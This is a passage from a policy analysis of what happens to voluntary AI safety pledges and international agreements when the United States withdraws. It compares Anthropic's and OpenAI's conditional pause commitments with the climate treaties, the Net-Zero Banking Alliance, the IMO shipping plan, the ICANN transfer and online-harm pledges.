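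The argument suits a company that wants to keep selling its models, but that doesn't make it wrong. Williams and Freund, who were at first rather negative about the new policy, accept that the problem is real. They also think the old commitment created a bad incentive, since a company that must pause when a model crosses a threshold has a reason to decide that the model hasn't crossed it. In their view, it is better for the company to be open about such constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't honour.

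Conditional promises may never take effect. Anthropic now commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. Neither condition applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor. If there were four competitors and an independent 80% chance of strong evidence about each, the chance of strong evidence about all four would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%. With nine competitors, it would fall to 13%. These figures are only illustrative, but one careless competitor, or one that is hard to assess, can release every company from such a promise. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not commit to doing so.

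Companies have attached similar conditions to their calls for a general slowdown. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind also expressed support. No company offered to go first. According to the Future of Life Institute, the proposals would take effect only if companies in several countries, including China and the United States, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

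Anthropic began weakening its commitments before the United States changed course. It widened the escape clause in its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024, while Biden was president. The American change probably made the retreat worse indirectly, by removing the prospect of common rules. Regulation is the most direct way to bind competitors, but Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of the policy, wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely".

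Others reply that published frameworks, safety staff and laws make it damaging for a company to retreat from its pledges. Publication has certainly made the changes visible. Anthropic keeps its old versions online with a list of changes, and OpenAI announced its conditional clause itself. There is weaker evidence that retreating harms a company. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises worthless. Anthropic seems to have withstood this loss of reputation, which may affect careful and careless developers alike. One of the index's experts thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If all pledges lose credibility together, a company gains less by keeping its own.

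Staff can slow a company's retreat from its safety pledges only if the company gives them some authority. Anthropic has an officer responsible for its policy, channels for employees to report violations and a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures. Its board must approve any change to the policy, and approved one in February 2026. At OpenAI, leaders can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. The index's experts found no defined decision-maker or oversight body in xAI's framework, and considered its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

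Laws have had a clearer effect, mostly on what companies must cover and disclose. OpenAI removed persuasion from its voluntary framework in April 2025. On 28 May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets Californian and European requirements. This framework includes "harmful manipulation" among the risks OpenAI assesses. Persuasion and harmful manipulation aren't identical, but the law appears to have brought back much of what the company had dropped. The new framework also has a section on reporting incidents externally. In the 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute recorded OpenAI as having no written requirement to notify any outside body.

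California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, but it did not prevent the change, because developers write their own frameworks under the law. The EU's code goes further by having signatories agree to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, but each company sets the criteria. So far, promises to publish have lasted much better than promises to stop. A promise to stop if competitors do the same could still be useful, but only if each company can check what the others are doing.

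## Climate agreements after American withdrawal

A government that cuts emissions is in much the same position as a developer that holds back a model, because it bears the burden itself while others share the benefit. Unlike AI policy, climate policy also has a record of agreements that the United States has abandoned. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001. Donald Trump has taken the country out of the Paris Agreement twice, and is now taking it out of the UN climate convention, under which both agreements were made.

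### Binding targets in Kyoto, voluntary ones in Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set legally binding limits on industrialised countries' emissions, at first for 2008 to 2012. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, which is also a treaty, each country chooses its own target. Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, describe the core legal duty as preparing and reporting these targets regularly. A country doesn't break the treaty just by missing its target, so the content of the targets works much like soft law.

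The Kyoto Protocol took effect without the United States, but only because Russia ratified it. The protocol required ratification by industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so the others could not reach the threshold without one of them. European support for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization probably helped persuade it to ratify in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005.

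The Kyoto Protocol's larger losses came years later. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Japan and Russia stayed but refused new targets for 2013 to 2020. Japan argued that an agreement without commitments from the United States and China was neither fair nor effective. The countries that took new targets produced only about 15% of the world's emissions.

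Kyoto's long list of members hid much of this loss of coverage. A commentary published by LSE points out that support for Kyoto was "cheap" for China and India, because the protocol set no limits for developing countries. Canada decided to leave ten years after Bush's decision. It had its own reasons, but leaving would have been harder to defend if the United States, its main trading partner, had accepted a target. AI commitments have faced an unfriendly American government for less than two years, so they could still lose supporters.

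### The exits from Paris and from the climate convention

| Agreement | American decision | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Bush announced in March 2001 that he would not ratify it | Never a party |
| Paris Agreement | Trump announced an exit in June 2017 | Out from 4 November 2020 to 19 February 2021 |
| Paris Agreement | The United States gave notice on 27 January 2025 | Out since 27 January 2026 |
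| UN climate convention | The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 | Still a party until 27 February 2027 |

The first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because a country must be a party for three years before it can give notice, and must then wait another year. The earliest possible exit date was the day after the 2020 presidential election. Pickering and colleagues (2018) expected this delay to weaken the signal that the decision sent to others, according to Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*. Joe Biden won the election, and the United States returned in February 2021 with a promise to cut its emissions by 50 to 52%, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. By 2025 the three years had passed, so the second withdrawal required only the year's notice recorded in the United Nations' *United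 States of America* (2025).

When the second exit took effect, the United States was the only country to have quit the agreement, as Schonhardt (2026) notes in *So long, Paris*. Pickering and colleagues had considered Turkey, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia the most likely to defect. Indonesia and Saudi Arabia stayed. Turkey, which had signed the agreement without ratifying it, ratified in October 2021 and hosted the UN climate talks in 2026. Five of the eight signatories that had not ratified by early 2020 have since done so.

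The American exit from the climate convention, which Trump ordered in his January 2026 memorandum, has legally begun but is not complete. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later, according to the United Nations' official notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2026). Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* reports that the United States is the first country to announce that it wants to leave the convention.

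Leaving the convention will make it harder for the United States to return to the Paris Agreement, because only parties to the convention can join. Biden needed only a letter and thirty days to rejoin Paris, but a future president will have to rejoin the convention first. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be enough or whether a president would need a new two-thirds vote. Non-binding AI commitments are easier to resume, since a president who wanted to support the Hiroshima code again could do so the same day.

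### Targets and emissions

Several large emitters raised their targets after Trump's first announcement, and there was no general move to lower them. In September 2020, weeks before the American exit took effect, China promised carbon neutrality by 2060. Japan and South Korea promised it by 2050 the next month, and in December the EU raised its planned cut for 2030 from 40% to 55%. Some of these governments may have expected Biden to win and bring the United States back, but China at least made its promise before the election. Brazil and Mexico were exceptions, revising their baselines in December 2020 in ways that allowed higher emissions in 2030 than their earlier targets had.

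The next round of targets, due in 2025, was weaker. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates each year how much the world would warm if countries met their targets. Its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gave a range of 2.3 to 2.5°C, down from 2.6 to 2.8°C a year earlier. But a change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the drop, and the American exit would soon cancel another 0.1°C, so UNEP concluded that the new targets had barely helped.

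Borenstein (2026) reports in *UN projections say world is losing ground* that UNEP's estimate rose to 2.6°C in 2026, which UNEP attributed to the American exit and to revised figures for past emissions. The increase is poor evidence that other countries reduced their efforts, because removing the American target would raise the estimate even if no other country changed anything. UNEP's projection based on current policies stayed at 2.8°C.

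The remaining targets are still far too low. If countries meet them all, emissions will fall by 11 to 15% between 2025 and 2035, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). UNEP's most favourable scenario, in which warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and later returns to 1.5°C, needs a cut of 45%.

Global emissions were about 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, close to 2024's total. They grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year from 2016. The period of slower growth includes both American exits from the Paris Agreement, but it doesn't show that the agreement worked, because the pandemic, slower growth in China and cheaper solar power also reduced emissions.

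American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, as electricity demand grew and power stations burned more coal. Borenstein reports that the 124 countries with rising emissions added a total of 189 million tonnes, so the United States accounted for 70% of that increase. Every other economy among the twenty largest cut its emissions or slowed their growth. After one year, the clearest change in conduct has therefore been in the United States itself. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP had expected lower emissions elsewhere to outweigh the effect of the American policy reversals in the coming years.

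### Money and the yearly negotiations

Finance has held up less well. When Trump first announced an exit, the United States had paid $1 billion of the $3 billion it had promised to the Green Climate Fund, which supports projects in developing countries, and he withheld the rest. Other donors filled much of the gap. In 2019 they promised the fund about $9.8 billion for its next four years, and Britain, France and Germany each doubled their earlier pledges. Bloomberg Philanthropies offered $15 million to the convention's secretariat, which had relied on the United States for about a quarter of its budget.

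There has been no similar rescue since 2025. Most rich countries' multi-year pledges of public climate finance expired that year, and only five countries have announced new ones, according to *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026). The total pledged has fallen from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Britain is the only major donor among the five, and Germany, France and Japan have yet to set out their plans.

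Actual spending will probably fall by less, because governments can spend money without announcing it years ahead. The EU and its members provided €32.3 billion of public climate finance in 2025 (Council of the EU, *Council publishes 2025 international climate finance figures*, 2026). But Germany gave €4.7 billion that year, missing the €6 billion target it had exceeded in 2024 (Wettengel, *Germany misses international climate finance target amid budget cuts*, 2026).

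Official totals also overstate how much money reaches poor countries. *The Climate Finance Files* (Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz, 2026) traced individual projects from promise to payment and found that rich countries paid $60.4 billion in 2024. The OECD's total for that year was $101.6 billion, but it consists mostly of promises. The countries that provided 64% of direct government finance in 2024 have since cut their aid budgets or plan to.

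The experts Gabbatiss consulted pointed to wars, strained budgets and the rise of the far right, so the American exit cannot be blamed for all of this. American policy may still have contributed indirectly, since European governments were cutting aid while the United States pressed them to spend more on defence.

The parties to the Paris Agreement are also finding it harder to renew their commitments. The United States sent no delegation to the 2025 climate talks in Brazil, according to Scientific American. At COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, countries failed to agree on the main text. The EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected a draft that had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, mostly blame the EU, which had threatened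 to walk out. They write for the Third World Network, which generally argues for developing countries, but both accounts describe a dispute among the countries that remained in the agreement.

At the Antalya talks, countries adopted decisions on finance, adaptation and support for workers who lose their jobs in the move away from fossil fuels. About 80 of them also signed a separate target to get 35% of their energy from electricity by 2035. Countries postponed guidance on what national targets should contain, although that guidance would have mattered more for the next round.

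Other governments have tried to replace American leadership. China, the EU and Canada began jointly convening climate ministers in 2017, after Trump's first withdrawal announcement, and still do. At their meeting in Brussels in June 2026, China's environment minister promised that the absence of some countries would not slow the work, according to the Thai news site RYT9. No group of comparable weight works on AI without the United States. China has large AI developers, but it is not part of the OECD principles, GPAI or the Hiroshima process.

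### Whether an American exit weakens other countries' effort

Researchers have tried to estimate, with opinion surveys and simulations, how much more other countries would have done if the United States had stayed in the Paris Agreement, because the agreement's record can't show this. The answer depends mainly on reciprocity, or how much each country adjusts its own effort to what others do.

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz 2013) found little support for reciprocity of this kind among ordinary citizens. It analysed a 2009 survey of the United States and twelve European countries, including Turkey, that asked people whether their country should do as much as it could or only as much as others did. On average, 79% of respondents wanted their country to do as much as it could, as did 76% of Americans. In a World Bank poll of sixteen countries, most of them developing,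 86% wanted their country to act even if others did not, 8% only if others did, and 3% only if others did not.

Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and some may have chosen the answer that sounded more generous. Governments also have to think about industries that compete with foreign ones. But the surveys suggest that voters will not demand weaker climate policies just because another country has left.

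Tingley and Tomz also found that many citizens would support economic sanctions on polluters or shaming them in international forums, especially when the polluter was violating a treaty. Such support is little help against the American exits, because the United States followed the treaties' exit procedures. It is even less help for AI, because a country that abandons the OECD principles violates no treaty obligation.

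Sælen and colleagues simulated how governments might respond to one another. Their model has 162 actors, with the EU counted as one, and starts from real data on emissions and targets. Each actor's target is what it would do anyway plus a response to the others' effort. If its reciprocity is 0.5, it raises its own effort by half a percentage point when it sees the others' effort rise by one point. In judging that effort, it weighs promises and delivery equally, gives more weight to large emitters, and discounts promises from countries that have failed to keep earlier ones.

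They found that the effect of an American exit depends critically on how strongly countries reciprocate. The exit first affects American emissions but eventually does more damage through other countries' emissions. Even a temporary exit makes it much harder to keep warming below 2°C. To stay below that limit, the other countries would have to raise their targets at the first opportunity, keep nearly all their promises and stay highly confident in the agreement's institutions.

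A simplified version shows why the leader's size matters so much. Suppose that every member contributes w on its own account plus r times the average effort of the whole group, weighted by each member's share of the activity. When all take part, each contributes w/(1 − r). If a leader with share s stops contributing and the others adjust, their effort falls by this proportion:

fall in others' effort = rs / (1 − r(1 − s))

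The table applies this to the two illustrative shares used earlier for the United States, 13% of emissions and 75% of frontier computing.

| Reciprocity (r) | Leader has 13% of the activity | Leader has 75% of the activity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No fall | No fall |
| 0.2 | 3% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 34% | 75% |

If reciprocity is weak, as the surveys suggest it is for climate, other countries hardly react to an American withdrawal. AI looks worse because the American share is far larger than in climate, and because OpenAI and Anthropic have both written reciprocity into their safety frameworks by making some safeguards depend on what competitors do. The comparison is less direct for governments, because American companies may keep their safeguards after their government loses interest.

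Sælen and colleagues could not measure reciprocity, so they tried a range of values. They also left out countries that do less when others do more, although many economic models of climate policy predict this behavior. If such countries were common, an American exit might lead others to do slightly more.

Conditional promises may also be a poor way to encourage others. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger ran three experiments in ten high-emitting countries and found that a government's pledge increased support for ambitious policy abroad only when it was unconditional. If people who run AI companies respond the same way, a developer's promise to pause once everyone else does will persuade few others to join. That is a large assumption, because the experiments measured public opinion, not the decisions of competing firms.

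In *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, Urpelainen and Van de Graaf (2018) argued that an American exit would not undermine other countries' targets, because domestic politics and falling costs drove climate policy. They worried more that the loss of American finance could make it harder to raise ambition in the long run. Both points have held up fairly well. Their view that American emissions were unlikely to rise without new federal policies looks weaker after 2025.

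Pickering and colleagues compared the American exits from Kyoto and Paris. They expected Paris to suffer less because climate policy had more momentum, other forms of cooperation had become possible, and the exit would take years. But they warned that countries could stay in the agreement while lowering their ambition. The weak targets of 2025 fit that warning, though many countries had also set weak targets while the United States was a member.

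### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Voluntary pledges by companies have done much worse than those by governments. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks and United Nations backing, and grew to more than 140 banks. Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and to set targets for 2030 within eighteen months of joining.

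Republican politicians attacked the alliance from early on. In 2022 a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest American banks about their membership, and other Republicans argued that climate alliances in finance broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Goldman Sachs left on 6 December 2024, a month after Trump's election. The other five had left by 7 January 2025, before he took office and without any federal order to do so.

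The largest Canadian banks then left the alliance in January, followed by several Japanese banks in March. In April the remaining members voted to drop the requirement to align their business with a 1.5°C limit on warming, but HSBC, Barclays and UBS still left that summer. Barclays said the alliance no longer had the membership to support its work because most of the global banks had left. In October 2025 the members voted to close it. Its guidance is still available, but nobody checks whether banks follow it.

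Most of the banks said they would keep their own climate targets, and some have. But less than three months after leaving, Wells Fargo dropped its 2050 goal for the emissions it finances. Banks also had commercial reasons to retreat, since oil and gas companies are valuable customers. Political pressure may therefore have hastened a decision that some banks already wanted to make.

The alliance resembles AI safety pledges more closely than the Paris Agreement does. In both cases private companies made the promises, the largest companies are American, and one government can pressure them. The banks' departures also show that companies may leave before a new administration acts, and that foreign companies may follow even though Washington has much less power over them.

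The companies that report under the Hiroshima code are less exposed than the banks that made the climate pledge. Their reports describe what they do, without committing them to turn away customers. Each company also reports separately, so there is little basis for an antitrust case. A joint promise to pause development would be much more vulnerable, because competitors would be agreeing to withhold a product. The White House has also supported some safety measures since September 2026, whereas the banks' opponents never wanted a milder version of the climate pledge.

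Weakening the banks' standard failed to keep members in the alliance, although a similar concession helped preserve the OECD's minimum tax. Perhaps this is because governments could still collect the tax from companies that disliked it, while unhappy banks could leave the alliance.

### The shipping emissions plan

The United States has done the most damage to a climate agreement in an organisation it never left, the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In April 2025 members of the IMO, the UN body that regulates shipping, approved a draft Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. Shipping produces about 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The framework would have been binding, and would have required ships to reduce their emissions per unit of energy used, with two levels of target for 2028 to 2035. Owners of ships that missed the targets would have had to buy "remedial units",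 and the money would have helped developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

Before governments met in October 2025 to adopt the plan, the Trump administration threatened supporting countries with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia proposed a one-year delay, and members accepted it by 57 votes to 49.

The plan seemed to recover for a while. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reports that it came through another round of talks in September 2026 largely intact, despite an American push to weaken it. But a working group in November ended without an agreed text. Several delegations there argued that the treaty the plan would amend didn't allow any compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026).

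When members met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, they did not vote on the plan. They approved an outline for a different text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the main changes:

- One set of targets would replace the two levels at first and split in two later, but the outline gives neither the date of the split nor the size of the cuts.
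- Shipowners who missed a target could invest in green shipping projects, and earn a return on them, where the old plan would have made them pay into the fund.
- The rules would take effect in 2029 at the earliest, with ships having to comply from 2030.

Most countries still supported the plan's core design, and the EU, China, Brazil and the small island states backed the original version, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing the matter could have made the rules harder to implement, as Gao (2026) reports in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*. Seeking consensus instead of voting gave the opponents more influence than their numbers alone would have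 given them.

This supports Kemp's 2017 argument, cited by Sælen and colleagues, that a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the Paris Agreement than inside it. Van Coppenolle likewise argues that the second exit could lead to a stronger agreement. The failure in Antalya is a reason for doubt, since countries that want an agreement can also fail to reach one without American help.

The United States still has a seat in AI governance, as it did in the shipping talks. It will lead the G7 in 2027, and its control over access to the most capable models gives it leverage comparable to port fees and visas. The reported request to keep new models from British testers suggests the administration is willing to use that leverage. However, the shipping plan needed a vote before it could start, while companies are already answering the Hiroshima questionnaire. Obstruction like that at the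 IMO therefore threatens new or stricter AI commitments more than existing ones.

Shipowners have not been able to rescue the plan either, although many want it. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents them, told governments that the industry needs certainty before it can invest billions in ships that run on new fuels. Regional rules still apply. Since 2024, the EU has charged for emissions from large ships that use its ports, including foreign ones, and it did not need American consent.

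## Internet agreements without American leadership

The shipping plan stalled because governments had to approve it before anyone had to comply. The internet's basic technical rules don't need government approval. Network operators follow them without being ordered to, because a network that drops them loses contact with the rest. But governments and companies have also made pledges about human rights, hacking and terrorist content online, and a country can break those pledges and stay connected. Some AI commitments work like the technical rules, and others work like the pledges.

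### Why networks keep to common rules

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. To exchange data, they need common formats (protocols), a system of unique numerical addresses and one agreed set of names. The domain name system translates names such as oecd.org into numerical addresses. A computer looking up oecd.org for the first time starts with the root zone, a file that lists which servers handle each ending, such as .org. The .org servers then direct it to the OECD's own servers, which supply the address. If two networks relied on different root zones, the same name could lead their users to different websites, or to none.

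Suppose 1,000 networks of equal size use one system and 100 switch to an incompatible one. Each network that leaves can no longer reach 900 of its 999 partners, while each one that stays loses only 100. This discourages networks from leaving even without fines, but only while those leaving are a minority. If 750 left together, the others would lose most of their partners and would probably have to follow. The United States would find it hard to lead such a departure because only about one in twenty internet users lives there, even though American companies run many of the largest services. It may be easier in frontier AI, where most of the activity is American.

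The Internet Architecture Board (2018), a committee of engineers that gives the internet long-range technical direction, made the case for voluntary cooperation in a submission to the US government. It argued that independent networks would ignore a coordinating system that stopped working for them and replace it with another. It also noted that services such as Facebook need no coordination beyond the standard protocols.

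The rules are therefore self-enforcing only where computers need them to communicate. They don't constrain what a service does with the data it receives, because a company can sell its users' data without losing its connection to anyone. In the same submission, the board wrote that voluntary and market-based approaches had largely failed to deal with the trade in personal information.

### The transfer of names and numbers in 2016

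Until 2016 the American government had a formal role in this system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a Californian non-profit founded in 1998, kept the internet's central records under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. ICANN maintained the registers of protocol settings, allocated blocks of addresses to regional registries and processed changes to the root zone. For each change, the NTIA confirmed that ICANN had followed the agreed procedure, and Verisign, an American company, then edited the root zone file.

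Strickling (2016), in *Testimony of Assistant Secretary Strickling on Protecting Internet Freedom*, told senators that the NTIA's part was "largely clerical". He headed the agency and was defending the transfer against critics who said it was giving away the internet, so he had a reason to play down what the government was giving up. The contract gave the government no power over ICANN's budget or board, but it did provide some leverage, because the NTIA had put the work out to open competition in 2012 and could in principle have chosen another operator.

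The government gave up that leverage when the contract expired on 1 October 2016. A federal court in Texas had refused to stop the transfer, according to Strickling's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016). On 20 October the government stopped requiring Verisign to seek approval for changes to the root zone. ICANN and Verisign had tested the new procedure alongside the old one for 90 days, and NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship of the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority* (2016) describes the removal of the agency's check as the only operational change.

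ICANN's users gained more power over it than the US government had held. Five groups representing address registries, the two main types of domain, ordinary internet users and governments form an "Empowered Community". The Community can reject ICANN's budgets and changes to its bylaws, remove a director or dismiss the whole board. Strickling counted seven powers, while ICANN's *What are the Empowered Community powers?* lists nine. Governments can't use these powers alone. The NTIA had also refused to consider any plan that put an intergovernmental body in charge.

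The community has seldom tested these powers. Before the dispute over the proposed sale of the organisation that runs .org, it had done little more than approve board appointments and budgets, according to Domain Incite's *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*. ICANN blocked that sale in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. American officials can still put pressure on ICANN because it remains a California corporation, and the federal government kept its seat on the committee through which governments advise the board. The community's procedures were still in use in June 2026, when ICANN held a forum for members to discuss using one of their approval powers (ICANN, 2026).

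The first Trump administration looked into reversing the transfer. In June 2018 the NTIA asked the public, "Should the IANA Stewardship Transition be unwound?" IANA refers to the record-keeping functions. *US asks if it should take back control over ICANN* (Murphy, 2018) traces the idea largely to Senator Ted Cruz, who had argued that the transfer would give China and Iran control over Americans' speech. The agency's new head, David Redl, had told Congress that he was interested in ways to reverse the transfer and would recommend that a panel of experts study the options.

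The Internet Architecture Board replied that undoing the transfer would be like trying to "un-pop a balloon". ICANN had given the trademarks and the domain iana.org to a trust whose terms forbade returning them. The government would also have to rebuild the old arrangement without the people who had made it work, and even if it succeeded, networks could move their record-keeping elsewhere. The board oversees some of those records, so it had an interest in the outcome, but it was right that the transfer would be impractical to undo. The United States never restored the contract.

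The transfer of oversight to ICANN's community is strong evidence that a coordination system can outlast government oversight, but weaker evidence that it can survive a hostile exit. The United States announced the transfer in March 2014, set the conditions and waited while the community spent more than 26,000 working hours on a plan. American organizations also still run much of the system. Verisign, for example, still edits the root zone, now under contract to ICANN.

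The United States may have strengthened the arrangement by giving up control. Some governments had used American oversight to argue that the United Nations should run the system instead. In 2012, 89 countries backed a resolution in Dubai to give the UN's telecommunications agency more authority over the internet, and the United States was in the minority. By 2016, almost 30 of those 89 countries had supported the transfer to ICANN's community. Strickling credits this partly to the announcement of the transfer and partly to American diplomacy. His explanation is plausible, though he was praising his own policy.

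The closest parallel in AI is the international network of AI security institutes, which the American centre convenes. Its members could agree in advance on who would take over as convener and keep the shared testing methods if the centre stopped. ICANN's experience suggests that a plan like this is much easier to make while the leading state is still willing to help.

### Pledges that began without Washington

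Two later agreements started without the American government. France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting elections from cyberattacks and intellectual property from theft. New Zealand and France launched the Christchurch Call in May 2019, two months after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. Governments and companies that join it promise to work against terrorist and violent extremist content online.

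The first Trump administration declined to join either agreement, but both grew anyway. The Council of Europe's *Paris Call on cyberspace* reports that more than 50 states and 130 companies supported the Paris Call early on. It had 80 countries by the time the Biden administration joined in November 2021, according to Lyngaas's *US joins international cybersecurity partnership that Trump snubbed*. The Paris Peace Forum, where France launched the call, also lists 80 states, along with more than 700 companies and 350 civil society organisations.

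The Christchurch Call grew faster. Eighteen governments joined the two founders at the launch and 33 more followed in September 2019, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Joins Christchurch Call to Action*. The Trump administration had refused to join because of concerns about free speech. The United States joined on 7 May 2021, when Psaki (2021), in *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*, called countering online radicalisation a significant priority. By then, almost all the other governments had joined.

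Google, Facebook, Twitter, Amazon and Microsoft had supported the Christchurch Call while the US government stayed out. They added more to its coverage than most governments did, because they ran the services where people shared the videos. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic signed in November 2023 and agreed to report publicly on their efforts, according to GZERO Media's *Call to crack down on terrorist content* (2023).

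There is also some evidence of changed conduct under the Christchurch Call. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Christchurch Call* lists three crisis procedures that did not exist at the time of the attack, including one that companies run themselves. The procedures set out whom governments and platforms should alert and what they should do when footage of an attack starts to spread.

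The procedures had an unpromising start. In October 2019 a man attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and broadcast the attack on Twitch, which Amazon owns. The video stayed up for about half an hour, and users had to report it, according to Scoop's *Christchurch's legacy of fighting violent extremism online must go further*. When a gunman attacked a supermarket in Buffalo in May 2022, Twitch said it cut off the broadcast less than two minutes after the violence began. Copies still spread widely on other sites.

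Two attacks are too few to establish a trend, and the Christchurch Call wasn't the only possible cause of the faster response. In 2019 Australia made it a crime for platforms to leave such videos up, the EU was about to require removal within an hour of an official order, and no company wanted to be the next to broadcast a massacre. Still, the crisis procedures went beyond what companies already did. Companies also have a practical reason to keep them, since an early warning lets a company block a video before it spreads on its own service.

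Changes in conduct caused by the Paris Call are harder to find. Price (2021), in *The United States Supports the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, described American support as "consistent with our position", so joining required no change of policy. The German Marshall Fund, in *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms*, considers the call a useful place to develop ideas that governments can take into UN negotiations, even though it has no formal role there. The fund produced that assessment with Microsoft, one of the call's main corporate supporters. Influence on diplomatic drafts has some value, but it doesn't show that any government reduced its hacking.

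The American position on both calls is unclear. Neither is among the bodies that Trump ordered the government to leave in January 2026, but that may be only because being listed as a supporter involves no dues or meetings to end. The administration's objections to controls on online speech have grown stronger since 2019. In December 2025 it revoked the visas of several prominent Europeans over their work on platform governance, as Linzer and Bhatia (2026) note in *The U.S. Heel Turn on International Cooperation*. Active American support for the Christchurch Call therefore seems unlikely.

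The Christchurch Call has its own organisation, the Christchurch Call Foundation, to keep it going. The foundation's head, Paul Ash, was still discussing its work in the Lowy Institute's *How can we eliminate terrorist and violent extremist content online?* (2025), which also covered how global coordination was becoming more complicated.

### The Freedom Online Coalition after the American exit

The January 2026 memorandum is a more direct test because it took the United States out of two internet bodies that the country had helped found. One is the Freedom Online Coalition, whose member governments promise to protect human rights online. The United States chaired it in 2023. The coalition says it grew from 15 members in 2011 to 39 in early 2024, and it had 42 when Trump signed the memorandum.

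The United States formally left the Freedom Online Coalition on 10 February 2026, in a letter to Switzerland, that year's chair. The coalition regretted the decision and said the United States could return (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). No other departure appears in the minutes of the next steering committee meeting, *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #2 2026* (Freedom Online Coalition, 2026). Nine governments attended, including Germany, Britain and the Netherlands.

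The coalition also kept working. It had started its programme for the year on 4 February, and its task force on AI held a session at the Delhi summit. The steering committee discussed a joint statement for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and members broadly welcomed the idea. Kratsios had attacked the Global Dialogue in Delhi days earlier, so the coalition would have found it much harder to agree on such a statement if the United States had still been a member. In April it held a regional meeting in Abidjan, and it later renewed its network of outside advisers for 2026 to 2028, as Media Rights Agenda (2026) reports.

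A comparison of two statements about Iran is less encouraging. In 2022 the United States led a statement against an internet shutdown there, and every member endorsed it, according to Linzer and Bhatia. In February 2026, after Iran had imposed a near-total shutdown, the Freedom Online Coalition issued its *Joint Statement on Internet Shutdowns in the Islamic Republic of Iran*. When the committee met, 26 members, about 60% of the membership, and one observer had signed. The statement remained open for signatures, so the final number may be higher. Governments may also have held back because tension between Iran and the United States was rising. But one would expect such a drop if American diplomats had previously done much of the persuading.

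The effect on funding is difficult to separate from that of earlier cuts. The minutes record no loss of funding, although some of the extra training they describe depends on finding money for it. The US government had already cut programmes at the State Department's human rights bureau that paid for tools, such as virtual private networks, that help people get around censorship in Iran and elsewhere. Those cuts probably harmed internet users more directly than the loss of a seat at the coalition did.

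### The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise

The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise began in the Netherlands in 2015, with the United States among its founders. It helps countries write cybersecurity strategies, respond to attacks and train staff. Just Security's *U.S. Withdrawal from International Cyber Organizations Weakens Global Cooperation Against Cyber Threats* reports that it has more than 260 members and partners, including over 60 countries. Britain and Canada are members, according to MeriTalk's *White House Cuts Ties With GFCE Cyber Group*.

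The United States sat on the forum's steering committee and paid for several projects. These included coordinating cybersecurity aid in the Western Balkans, partly to counter Russian influence, and in the Pacific and South-East Asia, to limit Chinese interference. It also helped fund a programme to bring more women into UN negotiations on cybersecurity.

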